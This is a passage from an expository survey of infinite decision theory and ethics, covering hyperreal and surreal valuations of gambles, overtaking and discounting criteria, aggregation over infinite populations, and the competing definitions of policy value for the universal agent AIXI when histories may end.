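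That method has its own weakness, because adding a zero to a sum moves every later term and can change the sum's value. A reader commenting on a post by the blogger Schmied, in *A personal update on infinite ethics*, uses this to reverse a comparison between two streams of utility. The same numbers can be used to make two games. Game A has products 1 − 1 + 2 − 2 + 3 − 3 + ..., and game B has the same products with the signs reversed. If the even positions form a large set, both games are worth 0, because their totals return to 0 at every even position. But if a coin toss first decides whether the agent gets to play, and the agent counts it as the first toss, the products for A become 0 + 1/2 − 1/2 + 1 − 1 + ..., and the totals at the even positions are 1/2, 1, 3/2 and so on. A half chance of A is then worth ω/4, and a half chance of B is worth −ω/4. The agent is therefore indifferent between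 A and B but infinitely prefers a half chance of A to a half chance of B.

Schmied nevertheless finds Ord's approach convincing. He thinks reordering infinitely many terms destroys information that matters to their sum, so a method that keeps track of infinite sizes should be sensitive to their order. This answer is reasonable when the order is part of the thing being valued, but weaker for gambles, where the order may come only from the device that selects the payoff.

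### Ord's other limitations

Besides dependence on the ultrafilter, Ord lists five technical problems. One is that the sum has no natural endpoint, because a sum that runs to position ω/2 also covers every finite toss and the hyperreals have no smallest infinite number. Another is that he has no principled reason for using ω as the unit of infinity, though he suggests that the choice might be harmless, like choosing a particular platinum rod to define the metre. He has the same doubt about using 1/ω as the distance to keep from a point where an integral diverges.

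Continuous gambles need integrals, and his method evaluates an integral only at a list of separate endpoints. For example, the integral of 2π sin(2πx) from 0 to t is 0 when t is a whole number and 2 when t is halfway between whole numbers. His method assigns the integral from 0 to infinity a value of 0, ignoring the values between whole numbers. The method also sums only ordinary numbers, not hyperreal ones, so it doesn't directly evaluate a gamble with infinitely many prizes that each have an infinite value.

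Ord's objections about choice are more serious for an agent. Any infinite value for the St Petersburg game violates one version of the sure-thing principle, which says that a gamble should never be worth more than every one of its possible outcomes. An agent that values the game at L would trade a guaranteed outcome worth L for a ticket, knowing it will win a finite prize and regret the trade. Assigning a finite value also fails, because cutting the game off after enough tosses leaves an ordinary gamble with a higher expected value. Ord's best guess is that we have to give up this version of the principle.

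His theory is also fanatical, meaning that it ranks any real chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, above every finitely good outcome. He doubts that assigning different values is the remedy, and suggests instead that morality may sometimes permit people to choose an option that isn't the best.

The same feature conflicts with the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. If the agent prefers a prize worth ω to the game and the game to nothing, the axiom requires some chance of the prize to be exactly as good as the game. If we count payoff by payoff, any positive real chance of the prize is better than the game, while a zero chance is worse. The chance would have to be L/ω, which is infinitesimal. When a reader asked why anyone should still maximize expected value without this axiom, Ord replied that the axiom is obviously false in such settings. He thought a version of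 the theory with hyperreal values would survive, but acknowledged that this needs checking.

### Surreal numbers and infinite prizes

The surreal numbers, which the mathematician John Conway constructed in the 1970s, don't require an ultrafilter. Each is the simplest number between a set of smaller numbers and a set of larger ones. When both sets are empty, the number is 0. The simplest number larger than 0 is 1, and the simplest number larger than every whole number is ω, which is infinite. Arithmetic follows the familiar rules, so ω − 1 is smaller than ω, and ω − ω is 0.

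Chen and Rubio use these numbers for gambles that can have infinitely good or bad outcomes. In the following gambles, a coin determines the prize.

| Heads | Tails | Chance of heads | Usual value | Surreal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ω | 10,000 | 50% | +∞ | ω/2 + 5,000 |
| ω | 0 | 50% | +∞ | ω/2 |
| ω | −10,000 | 50% | +∞ | ω/2 − 5,000 |
| ω | −ω | 90% | undefined | 0.8ω |
| ω | −ω | 50% | undefined | 0 |
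| ω | −ω | 10% | undefined | −0.8ω |

The usual theory is indifferent among the first three and can't rank the last three. The surreal values rank each group from top to bottom, as most people would. Chen and Rubio also prove a representation theorem for finite sets of gambles. If an agent's preferences satisfy versions of the standard axioms that allow surreal probabilities, some surreal-valued utility function represents them. The continuity axiom still holds in this version because a probability can be infinitesimal.

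The agent still has to decide how large each infinite prize is, and this can reverse its choice. Chen and Rubio illustrate the point with Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinitely good afterlife makes it rational to live religiously. In their example there are three possible gods. Zeus rewards his own followers and damns everyone else, Athena rewards everyone, and Apollo rewards atheists and damns everyone else. Their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and there is a 0.1 chance of no god and an ordinary life worth 100. If every reward is worth ω and every damnation −ω, then:

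- following Zeus is worth (0.5 + 0.3 − 0.1)ω + 10 = 0.7ω + 10
- atheism is worth (−0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1)ω + 10 = −0.1ω + 10

The agent should follow Zeus. But if Apollo's reward is infinitely larger than all the others, the agent should choose atheism, given the same probabilities. If Apollo's probability is instead only 1 divided by the size of that reward, the agent should follow Zeus again. Chen and Rubio conclude that the wager can't replace evidence about which god exists. A designer also can't determine what the agent should do just by describing an outcome as infinitely good.

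### Surreal sums with infinitely many terms

*Surreal Decisions* covers only finitely many states, so it doesn't evaluate the St Petersburg or Pasadena game. In an earlier talk, *Great Expectations* (2015), Chen and Rubio explored four ways to extend the theory.

The first restricts the order of addition, for instance by requiring that the products never increase in absolute size. The Pasadena products are then added in toss order, and they add up to 0.693. But the result depends on how the agent describes the outcomes. Suppose an extra coin toss follows each gain without affecting the payoff. Each gain becomes two outcomes, each with half the original product, so the products of the gains are 1/2, 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and so on, while the losses stay at 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on. In order of size, the sum now includes about two losses for every original gain. This lowers the game's value to 0.347,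 so the agent takes a sure 0.5 over the game.

The second proposal rescales the utilities, which doesn't change an agent's preferences. Chen and Rubio argue that some surreal rescaling always prevents the products from forming a conditionally convergent sum. They acknowledge that this is in tension with the simplest way to prove that an option with better products always has a larger sum. Their third proposal is a surreal version of Colyvan's relative expectation. It can handle finitely many infinite prizes, but it doesn't rank some pairs of gambles.

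The last approach gives every infinite sum an exact length. If a sum has ω terms, half of them gains and half losses, an order that uses two losses for every gain runs out of losses while gains remain, so it isn't a rearrangement of the whole sum. Chen and Rubio conjecture that the Pasadena game would then be worth almost exactly ln 2. But the game's definition doesn't include an exact length, so the agent has to choose one, much as it has to choose a stopping point in Ord's theory.

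Continuous gambles also require a surreal version of the integral. An early definition had fundamental flaws. Costin and Ehrlich (2022), in *Integration on the Surreals*, construct an integral for most functions that arise in applications, provided they behave regularly near infinity. For much broader classes, Costin, Ehrlich and Friedman (2015), in *Integration on the Surreals*, show that no explicit description can be proved to define a unique integral, even with the axiom of choice, which is an obstacle like the one for ultrafilters.

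A richer number system can therefore express an agent's ranking without determining it. In *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, Pedersen and Alexander (2025) prove that any coherent ranking of all gambles, including unbounded ones, has a numerical representation in some extension of the real numbers. Their standard of coherence is much like de Finetti's. They also prove that an agent with only a few coherent preferences can always extend them to such a ranking. Two agents can rank the Pasadena game and a sure 0.5 in opposite orders, and both rankings can be represented numerically.

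In these representations, the value of a sum of gambles is the sum of their values. At least one of Seidenfeld and colleagues' gambles X and Y must therefore be worth more than Z, although all three have the same distribution. Ord's payoff-by-payoff and ranked sums depend only on how likely each payoff is, so they give X, Y and Z the same infinite value and aren't additive across gambles.

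## Adding up endless futures and infinite populations

The infinite sums so far have been over the possible outcomes of a gamble. But even an agent that knows exactly what will happen under each policy needs a rule for combining infinitely many amounts if its rewards keep arriving forever or if it cares about infinitely many people.

Ord points out that infinities tend to arise even without an endless future, which few people expect. Suppose the world has a constant chance of ending each year, and the agent thinks this chance is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1%. If the yearly chance is h, the world is expected to last 1/h years, and the average of 1/h over that range is infinite. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, add that the mere possibility of an infinite future makes the expected total value of every option infinite or undefined.

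### Totals, averages and overtaking

Suppose an agent receives one reward at each step, and compare four ways of judging the whole stream.

- The total is the limit of the running total.
- The discounted sum uses the familiar weights 1, γ, γ² and so on.
- The long-run average is the limit of the running total divided by the number of steps. If it never settles, the agent can use its upper limit, the highest level it keeps coming back to, or its lower limit, the lowest such level.
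- The overtaking criterion compares streams in pairs. One stream is better than another if its running total is higher at every step from some point on.

| Stream | Total | Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, ... | +∞ | 20 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, ... | +∞ | 10 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, ... | +∞ | 9 | 1 |

Ord compares the total to a camera whose sensor turns a bright scene pure white. Taking the average is like putting a dark filter over the lens. The average distinguishes the first two streams but doesn't reflect the missing reward in the third, or any other loss confined to finitely many steps. The discounted sum distinguishes all three, but only by giving later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps away counts for less than a thirty-thousandth of a reward now.

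Overtaking ranks the three streams from top to bottom without discounting. Ord shows that it also gives exactly those rankings on which his hyperreal sums agree whichever ultrafilter we choose. Its weakness is that it leaves some pairs unranked, and this happens even in very simple problems. Jonsson (2017), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, describes an agent that makes one choice, after which its rewards follow automatically:

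- option A: 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...
- option B: c, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...

If c is 1.2, A is ahead by 0.8 after every odd step and behind by 1.2 after every even step. So neither option permanently overtakes the other, though other rules do rank them.

| Rule | A's lead over B | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| long-run average | 0 | tie |
| overtaking | 0.8 or −1.2 | unranked |
| average of the lead over time | −0.2 | B |
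| discounted sum, γ = 0.5 | 0.13 | A |
| discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | −0.15 | B |

The long-run averages would tie even if c were a million. A's discounted lead over B is 2/(1 + γ) − c, so with c = 1.2 the discounting agent switches from A to B when γ passes 2/3. As γ approaches 1, the lead approaches −0.2, the same number we get by averaging the lead over time, a method Jonsson calls average overtaking.

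This agreement is part of a more general result. Jonsson considers problems with finitely many states and actions, and policies whose choices depend only on the current state. He imposes five conditions on the agent's ranking of reward streams, one of which is that swapping the rewards of two steps makes no difference. Any policy that is best under such a ranking is also best under average overtaking. So in these problems, an agent that doesn't discount has little choice about which policies to count as best. The proof uses the fact that the rewards from a policy that depends only on the current state repeat in a cycle, apart from a remainder with a finite sum.

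### Blocks of zeros and ones

Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, describes a reward stream that never settles into a cycle. The reward is 1 for one step, 0 for two steps, 1 for four, 0 for eight, and so on, with each block twice as long as the one before. An agent can choose between this stream and a reward of 0.5 at every step.

| Steps so far | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 | 127 |
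|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total from the blocks | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 21 | 21 | 85 |
| Average from the blocks | 1 | 0.333 | 0.714 | 0.333 | 0.677 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Total from the constant | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 31.5 | 63.5 |

The average falls to exactly 1/3 at the end of each block of zeros and rises to nearly 2/3 at the end of each block of ones. It never converges, because the latest block always makes up about half of the history. An agent that uses the upper limit values the blocks at 2/3 and chooses them over the constant, while one that uses the lower limit values them at 1/3 and chooses the constant. Both agents would make the same choices whenever the averages converge, so a designer who tested them only on such problems could not tell them apart.

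Overtaking can't rank the two streams, because the stream with the larger running total changes in every block. Averaging the difference between the totals over time doesn't help, because that average also keeps changing sign. Discounting gives an answer for each γ. If we multiply the discounted sum by 1 − γ, so that a constant 0.5 is worth 0.5, the block stream is worth 0.520 when γ is 0.9, 0.499 when it is 0.99 and 0.501 when it is 0.999. The difference soon becomes very small, but it keeps changing sign as γ approaches 1, so a designer who says "discount as little as possible" hasn't chosen between the streams.

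Hutter also studies discounts that fade more slowly than γ^t. At each step, he takes the weighted average of all rewards from that step on, then asks whether this average approaches a limit as the agent gets older. With weights of 1/(k(k + 1)) at step k, the blocks are worth 2/3 at the start of every run of ones and 1/3 at the start of every run of zeros, so the average has no limit. With weights of 1/(k ln² k), which fade more slowly still, the value approaches 1/2, and the blocks tie with the constant in the limit. Hutter proves that the long-run average and the limiting discounted value are equal whenever both exist, provided that the weights never increase.

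### Waiting forever

A different failure can occur even when every history has a definite, bounded utility. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe an environment in which an agent can act or wait at every step. If it first acts at step t, it receives a reward of 1 − 1/t. It receives no other reward, and rewards are not discounted.

Acting at step 2 earns 0.5, acting at step 10 earns 0.9, and acting at step 1,000 earns 0.999. Waiting one more step always earns more, but waiting forever earns 0. The policies have a clear ranking, but none ranks highest, so the agent can't follow the instruction "choose the policy with the highest utility".

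A common way to handle an endless problem is to solve it for a finite horizon T and let T grow. The best policy for horizon T waits until step T and then acts. At any given step, the best policy for every longer horizon is still waiting, so the policies converge to one that never acts. The values of the finite-horizon policies converge to 1, but never acting is worth 0.

Letting the discount vanish has the same result. An agent that discounts by γ should act at about the first step beyond 1/√(1 − γ), which is step 4 when γ is 0.9, step 32 when it is 0.999 and step 317 when it is 0.99999. Each of these agents does fairly well, but the limiting agent never acts and so earns nothing. A short horizon that moves with the agent fails too. Hutter gives a nearly identical example in which an agent that always looks one step ahead decides at every step to wait and act at the next one, so it never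 acts.

The never-acting policy can also come from a rule that looks sensible over any finite life. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a paper on a theoretical agent that learns to act in unknown environments, describes an agent that can take l days of holiday after every √l consecutive days of work. It earns a reward of 1 for each day of holiday and nothing for work. If the agent will live 110 days, it should work for 10 days and then rest for 100. Repeatedly working for 2 days and resting for 4 would earn it only about 73. If it will live 10,100 days, it should work for the first 100. The longer its life, the later its best first holiday, and an agent that plans for an infinite life works forever and earns nothing. Repeating 2 days of work and 4 of rest would have earned it an average of 2/3 per day. The paper leaves open whether the choice of horizon is a marginal detail or a central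 problem for planning in general.

Wyeth and Hutter avoid the difficulty by requiring the utility function to be continuous, so that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. The waiting problem violates this condition because waiting a million steps and then acting has a utility close to 1, while waiting forever has a utility of 0. With finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, continuity guarantees that some policy is best. However, it also means that utility can't depend much on anything that only the infinite future settles. A designer who finds that too restrictive could instead ask for a policy within, say, 0.001 of the highest value that policies can approach, in which case acting at step 1,000 would be good enough.

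### Adding up by person or by time

When an outcome contains many people who live at different times, an agent can add up the utility in each person's life and then combine the lives, or add up the utility at each moment and then combine the moments. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne proposed the second method in 1993. In his version of overtaking, one action produces more utility than another if, after some point in time, its running total of utility is always greater.

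Cain (1995), in *Infinite Utility*, replied with an example now known as the sphere of suffering. Infinitely many immortal people live at fixed places in an infinite universe, with finitely many in any finite volume. An agent must create a sphere one foot across, which then grows by a foot a year. It can choose between two kinds:

- In a sphere of suffering, everyone inside suffers and everyone outside is happy.
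- In a sphere of happiness, everyone inside is happy and everyone outside suffers.

At any moment, finitely many people are inside the sphere and infinitely many are outside. Adding up by time therefore favors the sphere of suffering, which has produced infinite happiness and finite suffering by any given date. But the sphere eventually reaches everyone, so each person in the sphere of suffering world is happy for a limited time and then suffers forever. In the sphere of happiness world, each person suffers for a limited time and is then happy forever. Adding up by person therefore favors the sphere of happiness, and Cain thinks any reasonable form of utilitarianism must rank it higher.

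In Cain's other example, everyone is mortal and the population is finite at any time. A world begins with one person, its population triples at the end of each month, and everyone lives for eighty years and one month. A month with a headache is worth −1 to a person and a month without one is worth +1. Under one policy, each person has no headache in their first month and a headache in each of the remaining 960. The other policy reverses this.

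| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in their first month | 1 | 2 | 6 | 18 | 54 |
| Older people | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Running total if headaches come late | 1 | 2 | 5 | 14 | 41 |
| Running total if headaches come early | −1 | −2 | −5 | −14 | −41 |

Late headaches give a better total in every month, because newcomers always outnumber older people by at least two to one. Yet each life is worth −959 with late headaches and +959 with early ones. Adding up by month therefore conflicts with adding up by life, just as taking the expected reward at each step can conflict with totaling rewards within each history.

 

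If the world ends after any finite number of months, the policy with late headaches produces the higher total, because most people die before most of their pain arrives. Adding up by person gives the better answer only if everyone lives out their full life. As in the waiting problem, a policy that is better over every finite horizon is worse over an infinite one.

Cain suggests that a utilitarian could compare people first and use Vallentyne's rule only when each option is better for some people. Even then, the rule can rank the same options differently for different observers, because observers who move relative to each other can disagree about which events are simultaneous. Suppose an action causes an endless series of good events, C1, C2, C3 and so on, each worth 1, and an endless series of bad events, D1, D2, D3 and so on, where D1 is worth −1/2 and each later one is worth −1. For one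 observer, each C happens at the same time as the D with the same number. The running total is 1/2 after the first pair and stays there, so the action is better than doing nothing. For another observer, D1 happens first, then C1 together with D2, then C2 together with D3, and so on. The running total stays at −1/2, so the action is worse than doing nothing.

### Regions of space

An agent could also add up utility by place. Ord starts at a chosen origin, counts the utility inside a sphere around it, and lets the sphere grow. If utility has the same density ρ everywhere, the hyperreal total is (4/3)πρω³. Adding c units of utility at any one place raises the total by c, so the total reflects both finite and infinite changes.

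However, the answer can depend on the origin. Imagine people standing at every whole-number position on an endless line. In one world, everyone to the right of position 0 has a utility of 1 and everyone to the left has −1. In another, one person has a utility of 2 and everyone else has 0. If we start counting from position 0, the first world's gains and losses always cancel, so it is worth 0 and the second world, worth 2, is better. If we start from position 3, the region eventually contains six more people with a utility of 1 than with −1, so the first world is worth 6 and is better.

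In three dimensions the effect can be infinite. If one half of space is uniformly good and the other half equally bad, a growing sphere gives a total of +∞ when its center lies in the good half and −∞ when its center lies in the bad half. Time may have a natural starting point, such as the moment of decision, but Ord notes that physical space is widely thought to have none. He also sees no way to apply his method to a collection of people who have no locations by which to order them.

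### Individual gains and infinite reorderings

Adding up directly over people would avoid the need for an origin, but it leads to a conflict between two principles that are compatible in a finite population. Under Strong Pareto, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, an outcome is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Under Anonymity, rearranging the same levels of welfare among the same people makes an outcome neither better nor worse.

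Suppose there is one person for every whole number, positive, negative or zero. Everyone numbered 1 or higher has a welfare of 1, and everyone else has 0. If each person then takes the level of the neighbor one number higher, person 0 rises from 0 to 1 and nobody else changes. Strong Pareto implies that this is an improvement, but it only rearranges the original levels, so Anonymity implies that it is not. In a finite line, the person with the highest number would have to take the lowest-numbered person's old level, and so would fall from 1 to 0.

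Ord's example of delay shows why an agent can't avoid the problem by treating a delay differently from a loss at every step. Delaying the stream 1, 2, 3, ... by one step gives 0, 1, 2, 3, .... Taking one unit away from every step gives the same stream. An agent that counts the loss as bad must therefore count the delay as bad too.

A weaker principle, Finite Anonymity, requires indifference only when finitely many people change places. It is consistent with Strong Pareto, but no rule that assigns a real number to each outcome can satisfy both if there are enough possible levels of welfare. Basu and Mitra proved this in 2003, as cited in Goodman and Lederman (2024), *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*. The discounted sum violates Finite Anonymity, and the long-run average violates Strong Pareto. Overtaking satisfies both principles but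 leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. Complete rankings that satisfy both exist, but nobody can describe one explicitly.

Overtaking also requires an order in which to count people. Suppose outcome A gives 1 unit to every odd-numbered person and outcome B gives 1 unit to every even-numbered person, with 0 for everyone else. A overtakes B if we count two odd-numbered people for each even-numbered one, but B overtakes A if we count two even-numbered people for each odd-numbered one. Generations come in an order, but Goodman and Lederman point out that infinitely many people could belong to the same generation.

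They therefore replace Finite Anonymity with Permutation Invariance. If one outcome is at least as good as another, it must remain so when the same rearrangement of people is applied to both. This is compatible with Strong Pareto, but it makes A and B impossible to compare:

1. Suppose A is better than B. Swapping each odd-numbered person with the next even-numbered one turns A into B and B into A, so B would also be better than A. The same argument rules out B being better.
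2. Suppose they are equally good. Let A⁻ be the same as A except that person 1 gets nothing. A⁻ is worse than A by Strong Pareto, so it is also worse than B.
3. The groups that benefit from A⁻ and B are both infinite and have no members in common, so some rearrangement swaps them. A⁻ would then also be better than B, which is a contradiction.

Goodman and Lederman credit this result to Askell's *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (2018), which argues from similar principles that most infinite worlds are incomparable. For outcomes with finitely many levels of welfare, Goodman and Lederman add a principle about mixing outcomes and prove that no ranking can compare more outcomes than one that adds up the differences person by person and accepts the result only if it is the same in every order. One outcome can then be at least as good as another only if it is worse for at most finitely many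 people. If the steps in Hutter's stream were people, the blocks and the constant 0.5 would be incomparable, since infinitely many people would do better under each.

Askell accepts this incomparability, though she argues that it creates serious puzzles about which acts are permissible. *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (2026) instead concludes that a rational agent that wants only what is best for each of infinitely many individuals must care about some of them more than others. An agent could, for instance, give person n a weight of 1/2^n. Every weighted sum of bounded welfare then converges, and a gain to any individual raises the total. Outcome A is worth 2/3 and outcome B is worth 1/3, so the agent prefers A, but a different numbering of the same people could make it prefer B.

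## Valuing a policy when the history may end

The reward streams compared so far were certain to go on forever. An agent in an unfamiliar environment may also have to consider that its history could end, and it then needs a rule for valuing a history that does. Reasonable rules give different values even when rewards are bounded and discounted, so that no total can be infinite. The values differ because the agent's probabilities add up to less than 1. The problem comes from the theory of AIXI, a mathematical model of a universal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

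### AIXI

At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. It doesn't know what produces the percepts, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. Following Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, it gives each environment a starting weight of 2^-K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. An environment that needs 10 more bits than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. As percepts arrive, AIXI uses Bayes's rule to give more weight to the environments that predicted them well. It follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward, averaged over all environments by weight.

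*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains how this leads to a definition of intelligence, the Legg-Hutter score. An agent's score is its expected reward averaged over all computable environments and tasks, with simpler ones given more weight. AIXI maximizes this average, so by definition no agent scores higher.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no computer can run AIXI. If a program could compute AIXI's choices, someone could write an environment that runs the program, gives no reward as long as AIXI acts as the program predicts, and gives a reward of 1 at every step after AIXI deviates. AIXI would learn to expect no reward from its own policy, but because it also gives this environment some weight, deviating would eventually look better. This contradicts the assumption that the program computes AIXI's choices.

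### Beliefs with missing probability

Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing percepts. A program might halt, or it might search forever for a number that doesn't exist before printing the next reward. AIXI has to include these programs because no algorithm can identify them all in advance. Doing so would require solving the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program ever finishes. Suppose two programs have equal weight, and one prints a reward of 1 next while the other prints nothing. AIXI then assigns a probability of 1/2 to a reward of 1 and no probability to anything else.

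A belief distribution of this kind is a semimeasure: its probabilities for the next observation may add up to less than 1. If ν(x) is the probability that the history begins with x, then

ν(x) ≥ the sum of ν(xa) over every possible next symbol a

The difference between the two sides is the semimeasure loss at x. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which every string of n bits has probability 1/2^(n+1). The strings 0 and 1 have probability 1/4 each, so half of the probability is missing before the first bit. No more is lost after that, because the probability of each string splits evenly between its two continuations.

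Every semimeasure that starts from a total of 1 also corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over a larger set of histories that includes finite ones. In the example, the empty history has probability 1/2 and the endless sequences together have the other 1/2. So we can always assign the missing probability to histories that end. But a utility function for endless histories doesn't determine the value of a finite one, or whether the agent should regard the missing probability as a chance of ending.

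### Four definitions of value

Let r_t be the reward at step t and γ_t its weight, where the weights have a finite sum. The theory of AIXI includes at least four ways to value a policy.

- **Iterative value.** Take all histories of length m, multiply the total reward of each by its probability, add up the products, and let m grow. A history that ends before step m drops out of the sum, along with everything it earned.
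- **Recursive value.** Calculate the expected reward at each step, then add up the steps. A reward counts if the history lasts long enough to deliver it, whatever happens later.
- **Choquet value.** For every level b, find the probability that the total reward is at least b, then integrate over b. A history that ends counts toward a level only if every possible continuation would reach that level.
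- **Renormalized value.** At each step, divide the probabilities of the possible percepts by their sum, so that they add up to 1. Then take the ordinary expected value.

If all rewards are at least 0, the first three are, in symbols:

iterative value = limit, as m grows, of ∑ ν(h) × (γ₁r₁ + ... + γ_m r_m), over histories h of length m

recursive value = ∑ over t of ∑ ν(h) × γ_t r_t, over histories h of length t

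Choquet value = ∫ ν(total ≥ b) db, from 0 to ∞

The recursive value gets its name from an equivalent formula, in which a policy's current value is the expected value of the next reward plus the value of what follows. The mathematician Gustave Choquet published the Choquet integral in 1954.

If no probability is missing and rewards are bounded, all four definitions give the ordinary expected value. If utilities are unbounded, expected utility can fail to converge for agents with beliefs as broad as AIXI's, as a theorem by Peter de Blanc shows.

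### Leike and Hutter's two actions

Leike and Hutter use a simple environment to show how the iterative and recursive values differ. The agent chooses once between two actions. Action α gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. Action β gives a small reward ε, and the environment continues forever with no further reward. The table uses ε = 0.01 and weights of 1/2^t, so the first reward has a weight of 1/2.

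| Definition | α | β | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| iterative | 0 | 0.005 | β |
| recursive | 0.5 | 0.005 | α |
| Choquet | 0.5 | 0.005 | α |
| renormalized | undefined | 0.005 | unranked |

After α, every history of two or more steps has probability 0, so the iterative value is 0 even though the agent has certainly received a reward of 1. The Choquet value equals the recursive value because the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 at every step. Renormalizing fails because no percept can follow α, so the rule would have to divide zero by zero.

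Since ε can be arbitrarily small, an agent that maximizes iterative value may give up almost all the available reward. The definition can also make an agent indifferent between all policies. Suppose that at each step the history has a one-in-a-million chance of ending, whatever the agent does. The probability that it lasts m steps falls to zero as m grows, while the discounted total stays bounded, so every policy has an iterative value of exactly 0. The same risk hardly changes the recursive value of any policy if the weights are 1/2^t.

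The iterative value is nevertheless the original definition for AIXI with an infinite horizon. Leike and Hutter trace it to game-playing programs, which search m moves ahead, score the positions they reach, and work backward. That method is sound in a game where every line of play can continue to the depth of the search. The two definitions are easy to confuse because Leike and Hutter write V for the iterative value and W for the recursive one, whereas Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), swaps the letters. A programmer who copied "maximize V" from one work and the definition of V from the other would give the agent a different goal.

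### The perilous environment

The choice between α and β separates the iterative value from the other values, and an example from Wyeth and Hutter separates those from each other. In their "perilous" environment, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, the history has a one-half chance of ending before the reward arrives. The weights are again 1/2^t, so a reward of 1 at every step has a total value of 1.

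| Definition | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| iterative | 1 | 0 | safe |
| recursive | 1 | 2/3 | safe |
| Choquet, possible rewards 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 | risky |
| renormalized | 1 | 2 | risky |

The safe policy is worth 1 in every row because its history never ends. Wyeth and Hutter calculate the risky policy's value of 2/3 and note that its Choquet value is higher. The risky policy's other values follow from short calculations.

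To calculate the iterative value, we multiply the probability of each m-step history by its total reward and add up the products. The history lasts m steps with probability 1/2^m, and the total reward can't exceed 2, so the sum is at most 2/2^m, which goes to 0 as m grows.

For the recursive value, the reward at step t is 2, its weight is 1/2^t, and it arrives with probability 1/2^t. The sum is

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ...) = 2/3

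The risky policy's value depends on the order of events within a step. If the reward arrived before the history could end, each reward would be twice as likely to arrive, and the policy would be worth 4/3 instead.

To compute the Choquet value, the agent has to consider how each broken-off history might have continued. If the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step.

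| Rewards received before the end | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Total received | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Total if every lost step pays 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 |

The average of the third row, continued forever, is the recursive value of 2/3, and the average of the last row is 4/3. The integral also gives 4/3. Any endless history of 1s and 2s has a total of at least 1, so the levels from 0 to 1 contribute 1. Only histories in which the first reward of 2 arrives are sure to reach the levels between 1 and 1.5, so these levels contribute 1/2 × 1/2. The next contributions are 1/16, 1/64 and so on, and the total is 4/3.

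Renormalizing, the simplest case, divides each probability by the sum of the probabilities. After action 2, the only possible percept is a reward of 2, with probability 1/2. Renormalizing raises that probability to 1, so the agent values the policy as if it gave a reward of 2 at every step.

If action 2 pays some other amount R, the definitions set very different thresholds for taking the risk.

| Definition | Value of always taking action 2 | Better than the safe policy if |
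|---|---|---|
| iterative | 0 | never |
| recursive | R/3 | R is above 3 |
| Choquet, worst reward 1 | (R + 2)/3 | R is above 1 |
| renormalized | R | R is above 1 |

The iterative value also leads to plans that the agent won't carry out. Suppose action 2 gives a reward of 4. Taking it once and playing safe afterward has an iterative value of 1.25, because the history survives half the time and the weighted rewards then total 4 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2 = 2.5. This is better than playing safe from the start, so the agent takes action 2. If it survives, it counts only future rewards and faces the same problem with all the weights halved, so it again plans to take action 2 once and then play safe. An agent that recalculates at every step therefore always takes action 2, a policy whose iterative value is 0. Similarly, an agent that always plans to act one step later waits forever. Under the recursive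 value, always taking action 2 is the best policy at every step, so the agent follows its original plan.

### Adding a reward that never occurs

The Choquet value of 4/3 depends on every possible reward being either 1 or 2. Suppose the designer adds 0 to the list of possible rewards, although neither action ever yields it. The worst continuation of a broken-off history now adds nothing, so the total for that history is just the reward already received. The Choquet value of the risky policy falls from 4/3 to 2/3, and the agent switches to the safe policy, even though the environment and its reward probabilities have not changed.

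Wyeth and Hutter prove the general result in Theorem 11. If there are finitely many possible rewards, none negative, and 0 is one of them, the Choquet integral of the discounted total equals the recursive value. Their proof uses a lemma that replaces a Choquet integral with an ordinary average over finite and endless histories, in which each finite history has the utility of its worst continuation. When the lowest reward is 0, the worst continuation adds nothing to the discounted total.

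The lemma also gives a simple formula for the perilous environment. If every lost step counts as a reward of w, the risky policy is worth

2/3 + 2w/3

The recursive value sets w to 0, and the Choquet value sets it to the lowest reward on the list. Renormalizing gives the same result here as setting w to 2, the reward that action 2 would have given. The preferred policy changes at w = 1/2, so an agent using the Choquet value takes the risk if its possible rewards are 0.6, 1 and 2, but not if they are 0.4, 1 and 2.

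### Shifting every reward

In the umbrella problem, adding the same amount to every utility left the choice unchanged. This isn't true of an agent that maximizes recursive value, as Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) point out in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They interpret the semimeasure loss as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die, meaning that it will receive no more percepts and take no more actions. They compare any environment with such a loss to a second environment without one. Where the original might end, the second moves to a permanent state that gives the same percept and a reward of 0 at every step. Every policy has the same recursive value in both environments.

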